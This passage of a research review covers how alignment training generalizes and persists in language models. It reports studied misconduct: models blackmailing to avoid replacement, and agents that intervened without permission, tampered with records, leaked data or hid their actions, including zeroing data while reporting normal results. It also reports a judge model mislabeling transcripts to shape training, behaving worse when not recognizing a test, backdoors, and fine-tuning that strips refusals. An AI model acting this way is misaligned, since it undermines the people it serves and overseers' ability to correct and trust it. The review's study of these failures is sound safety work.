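| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which training on scenarios like the tests had not improved. Training on those scenarios therefore didn't make the model worse in other situations, but it made the test less useful for predicting behavior elsewhere. Two models that both scored about 1% on the test differed in how well they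 behaved outside it.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. To produce it, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. Claude then rewrote the answer to match the constitution more closely. Misconduct was 2% when the researchers skipped revising the questions, which was within the margin of error of the result from the full process, but 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers, hardly better than with no extra training.

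This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that content matters, because both datasets contained the same kind of dilemma in the same format. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't isolate why the rewriting helped. It may have improved the ethical reasoning, or simply changed how much the answers differed from what Sonnet 4 would have written.

The advice data were also closer to the tests than they seem. The researchers gave a model a summary of the failure, that Claude would take extreme action to advance its interests, asked it for relevant principles from the constitution, and built the dilemmas around those principles. The advice therefore addressed the same weakness as the tests, although it differed in format and in who faced the dilemma. Its success shows that a model can apply what it learns from giving advice to its own actions, but not that good advice on any subject would have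 prevented blackmail. The broader assessment is better evidence that the training transfers widely.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% without being trained on such scenarios. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

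Changing only the format of the training tasks also helped a little. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for it. With these tasks mixed into training, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. A model apparently doesn't need to practice being an agent for its refusals to carry over better to agentic settings.

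### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of Anthropic's alignment training on a smaller model to check whether Claude 4's misconduct came from pretraining or later training. Misconduct fell slightly and leveled off early, whereas it should have risen if the training had been rewarding it. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* similarly attributes most of Gemini's safety-related behavior to the combination of pretraining and SFT, not to reinforcement learning, but warns that this may not hold for other models.

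If habits from pretraining are the problem, changing them should help even without new examples of good conduct in chat. To test this, the researchers trained a base model on documents, then gave it a light round of ordinary chat training. Just 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct significantly, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A much larger collection, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than 22% because it comes from the blackmail test alone and from a model with much less training than Sonnet 4.

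Blackmail kept declining as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens. But the smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so their content differed as well as their size. Misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 when the researchers added about 12,000 stories describing an AI's inner life as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. They don't know whether the psychological theme was necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

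By contrast, OpenAI's stories about well-behaved AIs had almost no useful effect, perhaps because they were about AIs other than the one being trained, while many of Anthropic's documents described Claude itself. The later training also differed, since Anthropic tested whether the benefit would last through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

The researchers put four versions of a small model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This is a mild test, because the later training rewarded the kind of behavior the documents described. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from training on documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

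Models also didn't fully adopt the character that the documents described. Their answers about what Claude believes differed from their answers about what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still has this gap. A model can evidently learn what its character should be without consistently treating that character as its own.

### Two values from the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical chats that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a belief in affordable products, support for American products, or just a taste for certain cheeses.

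Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained Llama's tastes by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats.

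The chats were consistent with both values, so fitting them more closely could not have determined which one the model learned. This is strong evidence that tightness alone does not decide how behavior generalizes. It also complicates the content view, because the content that determined the value came from an earlier stage of training, not from the chats.

The documents left the model little to infer about the intended value. The pro-America collection published for *Model Spec Midtraining* has 6,400 documents, including a review of Monterey Jack and a cheese importers' newsletter. One of its largest categories has 1,400 documents on what the dataset calls a nationalistic philosophy. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can strengthen a value that a model has already read about as its own, but not that the model would work out the intended value without such documents.

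Jose and Stastny found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents that described test-cheating models as ethically consequentialist. After the model learned to cheat on coding tests, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments substantially more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

Yet their documents presenting cheating as acceptable had not stopped broader misalignment. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. Pretraining probably creates no strong link between tastes in cheese and views on American culture, so the cheese experiment may have been an easy case. They also caution that they tested only one model and that larger or better-designed sets of documents might work.

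### From chat to agents

Li and colleagues next tried the method on a problem closer to blackmail. In their tests, an email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. They wrote a specification of how a model should think about self-preservation, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification and then on single-turn chats that followed it. For comparison, they trained other copies only on chats that included written reasoning.

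| Model | Misconduct before | After chats with written reasoning | After documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

As with Anthropic's advice data, the training resembled the tests in theme but not in format. The specification discussed the fear of replacement, and the tests threatened the model with replacement. The results are therefore good evidence of transfer from chat to agentic tasks, but not of transfer to unrelated kinds of misconduct.

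In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors said that these Qwen models had already gone through chat training, unlike the base models in the cheese experiment. A reader argued that the order of training matters, because a model that already has a sense of itself might treat the documents as a description of how people want it to act, and merely play along. The author agreed that teaching the documents first is the default, and said the team had used finished models to test whether the method could improve models like those in production.

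Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules helps. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added narrower rules until it was as long as the second, so length can't explain the difference between those two. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations worked better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. With Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

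### Sixty-four times as many examples

Most of the experiments on advice, documents and specifications varied the kind of content the model learned from. Li and colleagues also ran one of the few that kept the kind of content fixed and varied the number of examples. They fine-tuned models on 1,250 to 80,000 chats, with or without first training them on the same 41 million tokens of documents.

Models that had trained on the documents did better at every size. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many chats to get similar results. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times if the chats included written reasoning. At a ratio of 40, 2,000 chats after the documents would do as much as 80,000 without them. But this ratio leaves out the text in the documents themselves. If a chat averages 500 tokens, 80,000 chats contain 40 million tokens, about as much text as the documents.

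With written reasoning and enough example chats, Qwen3-32B approached zero misconduct whether or not it had trained on the documents. More data of the same kind made good behavior in chat carry over better to agentic tasks, which supports the view that more alignment training makes behavior robust.

This evidence covers only larger datasets. The researchers trained only one model at each size and didn't test repeated passes over the same chats or a looser KL penalty. The chats were also examples to imitate, not comparisons. Once both versions scored close to zero, the test could no longer show a difference between them, and the documents might still have had an advantage on a harder test.

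### Another developer's attempt

*Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining* both come from Anthropic and its fellows program, and Jon Kutasov worked on both. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides some outside evidence. It adapts the methods to Gemini 3 Flash, using chats in the style of Anthropic's advice data and documents that describe Gemini as having the desired traits.

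They chose four tests that differed from the training chats. In one, the model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to make it endorse a delusion. In two others, it works as an agent and can break rules to meet a performance target or leak information to protect its autonomy. In the last, an auditor model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a trait. Training on the chats improved behavior on all four tests. Training on the documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. But the auditor test is not fully independent, because the team used it to refine the method.

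Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's general abilities. Models also learned to list the desired traits before they reliably displayed them. These problems support Anthropic's warning that other developers may find that implementation details matter.

The Google DeepMind team also tried preference data. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the preferred ones more likely, a problem other researchers have seen in smaller models. A bounded version of DPO sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to train stably. The team decided it wasn't worth using.

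Good examples can also teach a bad habit when they are too alike. The team trained the model on examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because the dataset contained too few cases where the right response was to answer directly.

The safety tests don't always detect such habits. The team suspected that answers opening with emotional validation were making the model more willing to endorse delusions, so they removed those answers from the data. The share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed.

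### What newer models still do

Since Claude Haiku 4.5, every Claude model has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in models from several developers. They built simulated workplaces, searched for scenarios that produced bad behavior, and then ran each model 20 times in three of those scenarios.

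The first scenario puts the model in an AI lab that is about to run an experiment the model has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. No Claude model hid an intervention, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team afterward.

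In the second scenario, a startup founder asks the model to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, a lab is about to publish a misleading safety result. In an earlier run of the third scenario, after management told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop the matter, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped word a message to outside researchers. The table shows how often each Claude model acted badly in 20 runs.

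| Model | Intervened without permission | Tampered with records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The last column counts only leaks by the model itself, so it would leave out the coaching of the employee. These figures don't give a reliable ranking, because the researchers deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models. Even a count of zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. But the table shows that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behavior in other difficult situations.

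The fourth case study is the most relevant to preference data, because language models now supply many of the judgments used in training. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, such as one to maintain a system for monitoring citizens, and asked whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no.

When the prompt said that transcripts labeled noncompliant would train future models not to behave that way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said this about transcripts labeled compliant, it mislabeled 3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the model was choosing labels partly for their effect on training. With a stricter definition of compliance, its error rate in the first condition fell to about 7%. With the original definition and an option to decline,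 it was still 17%.

Most models from other developers mislabeled less than 15% of the transcripts in the first condition, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of. A judge that mislabels refusals it approves of would introduce its own values into the preference data, and a policy fitted more tightly to its labels would reproduce those values more closely.

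This failure is very different from blackmail for self-preservation, because the judges were often protecting conduct they considered ethical, against their users' instructions. Training a model to reason about ethics might encourage this failure as well as prevent blackmail. But Lynch and colleagues compared finished models without varying their training, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

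A perfect score on the blackmail test also doesn't fully establish how a model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Its training on scenarios like the test may have taught it to recognize them, but showing this would require repeating the measurement on a similar model trained only on data less like the test.

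## Whether aligned behavior survives later fine-tuning

Good behavior that carries over to new situations can still disappear with further training, which is common. Developers follow preference training with reinforcement learning on math and code, and companies fine-tune finished models on their own data. If heavier alignment training made good behavior harder to undo, that would be a strong reason to fit preference data tightly. Experiments on small models mostly haven't found this effect, although OpenAI's trait training seemed to make behavior more persistent.

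### A pull back toward pretraining

The best-known explanation for the fragility of alignment comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. A model trained on several datasets has to share its limited capacity among them, and the largest dataset gets most of it. Ji and colleagues considered what happens when a small third dataset joins a huge pretraining set $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment set $D_2$. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to both gets worse, at speeds related by

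$$\frac{\text{rate of loss on } D_2}{\text{rate of loss on } D_1} \;\propto\; \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If a model were trained on 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 200 million tokens of alignment data, later fine-tuning would worsen its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

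If elasticity exists, it should be easier to move a model back toward its starting point than away from it. To test this, three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were fine-tuned, and three checkpoints of each were saved. Later checkpoints were then trained on earlier ones' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps ranged from negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721) to large (0.2268 against 0.3229). Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so it may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

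Ji and colleagues' second experiment tested how models with different amounts of alignment training respond to later training against it. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scored by the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive. The other was to answer single questions safely, scored by a separate safety model. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior started with higher scores, but in an effect the paper calls rebound, their scores fell faster when the opposing training began and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer.

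As in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of 12 models, we would expect part of the bigger fall because the better-trained models started higher. They also finished lower than the other models, which is more troubling.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains rebound by saying that a more deeply aligned model is further from its stable pretrained state and so is pulled back more strongly. But this doesn't follow from the compression theorem, which compares two datasets within one model. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 alignment examples cuts the ratio in the formula tenfold, so if anything the theorem supports using more alignment data. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the data at once, whereas real fine-tuning happens in sequence and the most recent data have an advantage.

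Rebound could also have a simpler cause. Positive and negative film reviews share most of their vocabulary and structure, so a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews may learn to write negative ones from fewer examples. This would also explain why the effect appeared when Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first. They found that the initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, but such models generally learn faster.

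Ji and colleagues also saw the effect in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, though only on film reviews. It also appeared when they used DPO rather than imitation for the opposing stage. However, they instilled the good behavior with SFT in every case. Their experiments therefore show that one simple behavior learned from a few thousand examples can be easy to reverse, but not that a closer fit to a large and varied set of preferences would be.

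### Longer training and more varied training

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) separated the length of alignment training from the variety of its data. They started from models with only pretraining and basic instruction training, taught them to answer safely, and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to misbehave likewise recovered after a few steps on good data. Longer training therefore gave no visible protection, but unlike Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues didn't find that it made the final result worse.

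Huang and colleagues built four sets of safety examples, ranging from refusals that all followed one template to refusals in many styles. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B trained on the more varied sets were safer, and they lost that safety more slowly during later fine-tuning than versions trained on the narrow sets. They still lost it more slowly when the researchers compared versions at equal levels of safety, and when the later training used an ordinary instruction dataset unrelated to safety.

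Their theory gives a reason. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer will be aligned, $a_i$ the chance that its next token is $i$ if the answer is aligned, and $b_i$ the same chance if it isn't. In the simplest version, the model's own distribution contributes a pull of

$$-p\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where a negative value means a pull away from alignment. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and unaligned answers have ten equally likely openings. If every aligned answer opens with the same token, the pull is −0.89. If aligned answers also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

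The change in behavior also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The formula therefore doesn't imply that the most thoroughly aligned model changes fastest. It covers only SFT on limited data, and Huang and colleagues leave DPO and RLHF to later work.

They also found that when they reversed models' alignment and then retrained it, the models that had first been aligned for longer relearned faster, even from the same starting score. Longer training may therefore make good behavior easier to restore without making it harder to lose. The same applies to bad behavior, so a misaligned model that developers have repaired can relapse quickly.

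Some behaviors learned in fine-tuning survive later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only with a trigger, and it persisted through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training. The paper treats this as more evidence that alignment is shallow. But the backdoor was also learned after pretraining, so a general pull toward pretrained behavior should have erased it too. Perhaps it survived because the safety training rarely covered the situations in which it appeared. If so, whether a behavior lasts depends on whether later training disturbs the particular mechanism that produces it.

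### Alignment a few words deep

For refusals, that mechanism seems to lie mostly in the opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained base models. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two versions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The aligned Llama began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

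The first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Without alignment training, Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When researchers started its answer with one of five stock refusals and let it write the rest, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so alignment training can succeed just by making that opening more likely.

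This is also why a low training loss says little about what has changed later in the answer. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer half the time and, once it has started, continues it 90% of the time. If training lowers the chance of a harmful start to 0.01%, the full harmful answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, but the model still continues 90% of the harmful answers it starts.

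The DPO loss has the same limitation, because it depends only on a total over all the tokens in each answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.13 requires a gap of 20 nats between the preferred and rejected answers. The policy can get all 20 nats from the rejected answer's first token, or 0.1 nats from each of 200 tokens. The loss is the same either way, but in the second case the policy has learned to avoid the harmful content throughout the answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this either. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful beginning, so training has little chance to penalize it for failing to recover from one.

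To make alignment last beyond the opening words of an answer, researchers trained Llama on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. When an answer had already started harmfully, the training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

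Preference training can also affect later tokens in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. Because the two ratios are close, the staged method seems to have increased suppression throughout the answer rather than shifting it toward later tokens. In this case, a stronger effect of preference training went together with more robust refusals.

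### What ordinary fine-tuning disturbs

Qi and colleagues also showed how harmless data can weaken refusals. An aligned chat model assigns high probability to opening its answers to ordinary requests with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many task datasets omit such openings, so fine-tuning on them produces large updates for the first tokens, which may also change how refusals begin. Llama's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after only 10 training steps on dialogue summaries, and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

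The researchers tried limiting how far fine-tuning could move the first five tokens. If training has already raised a token's log-probability by $g$ nats above the aligned model's, their method multiplies further updates for that token by

$$2\sigma(-\beta_t\, g)$$

$\beta_t$ is 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so a rise of one nat shrinks the updates to 24% of their normal size. It is 0.1 for later tokens, so the same rise leaves the updates at 95%. The table shows harmful-answer rates after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. A "gradual start" means raising the learning rate slowly over the first 10 steps.

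| Fine-tuning task | Standard | Standard, gradual start | First-token limits, gradual start | Standard, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The paper's main comparison gave a gradual start only to the new method, and the table shows that this accounts for nearly all of the benefit on ordinary data. On deliberately harmful data, the limits helped but the gradual start didn't. Gemma, trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, lost almost no safety on any of the three tasks. Much of the fragility in these experiments therefore came from abrupt early updates rather than from how tightly the original alignment training had fitted its data. The recovery examples helped even without a gradual start, which is better evidence that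 the content of alignment data can make behavior last.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses in safety. After SFT or DPO, models gave harmful answers close to 0% of the time, but fine-tuning them on just 100 harmless examples raised that rate to up to 85.7%. Examples chosen because they conflicted with safety training did about as much damage as random ones. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

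Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents a request as harmful, but that this representation is no longer linked to its output.

They also measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. Alignment had reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, but that didn't prevent the collapse. At least part of the reduction probably reflects low loss on refusals rather than robustness, because the measure uses squared gradients, which shrink automatically as the model becomes more certain. In a simple two-way choice, raising the probability of refusing from 50% to 95% cuts the measure by a factor of 100.

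Training a small adapter instead of all the weights slowed the early loss of aligned behavior in these experiments, as did a method that seeks flatter solutions. Both gave less protection as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

### Six ways of fitting the later data

The fine-tuning objective may also matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five aligned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on harmless tasks, using six objectives: SFT, DPO, ORPO, inoculation prompting, SFT with a KL penalty, and conditional fine-tuning, which marks examples with tags such as "safe". They kept the tasks, adapters and optimization settings the same throughout and varied the amount of training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They measured how often five standard jailbreak prompts succeeded.

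With up to 50,000 tokens, the objectives were about equally robust. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, their robustness differed, most clearly on school mathematics. Models trained with SFT and DPO became more vulnerable as they got better at the task, while vulnerability grew more slowly with the KL penalty and was lowest with ORPO. After 400,000 tokens or more, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting also showed persona drift, agreeing more often with statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change.

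Here a closer fit to new data did erode old behavior, and DPO was no safer than imitation. ORPO preserved more of the model's safety, but the model did worse at math. At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO-trained Llama model 8.7% of the time, and it solved 60.0% of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. ORPO's safety advantage may be partly due to the model learning less from the new data.

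The averages over all budgets are also less clear than the headline result. For Llama trained on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty, the highest rate among the six objectives. On the other three tasks, the objectives differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, less than the margin of error on each figure. Averaging could hide differences that appear only at large budgets, but these results are hard to reconcile with a consistent benefit from the KL penalty. The penalty was also very weak, adding only 0.001 to the loss for each nat of divergence.

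The data also differed slightly between objectives. DPO and ORPO need rejected answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe ones, which gave both methods safety information that plain SFT lacked. DPO still became more vulnerable. However, the paper's formula for DPO omits the reference policy that normally anchors it. If the code omitted it too, the result may not apply to standard DPO.

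### Why trait training may have lasted better

Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's trait-trained model and a model without reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. The fine-tuning did much less damage to the trait-trained model outside health, but almost as much on HealthBench. Only the HealthBench result is comparable to the small-model studies, because Ji and colleagues trained a behavior, then its opposite, and tested that same behavior. The result outside health therefore doesn't contradict those studies, though it seems to. A model can easily lose a behavior that later training directly opposes and still resist damage in other areas.

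OpenAI's alignment conversations were also more varied, covering 15 traits in 12 domains, whereas Ji and colleagues taught one behavior at a time. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this variety should slow the loss of aligned behavior. The grading may also have helped. A stock refusal can satisfy a safety rater in its first few words, but a plan for updating warehouse robots has to be sensible throughout. Rewarding such answers probably changes the model's behavior well beyond the opening tokens, although nobody has measured this for the trait-trained model.

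The conflict may also arise partly because OpenAI's comparison can't separate the effects of trait training from those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Even if the amount of training explains the persistence, that isn't evidence for a tighter fit to preferences.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same preference data and vary only the number of steps or the KL penalty. Researchers would then put each copy through the same ordinary fine-tuning, with a gradual start, and test it at several points. They would also need to compare copies that start this fine-tuning with equal scores, as Huang and colleagues did when they varied the data.
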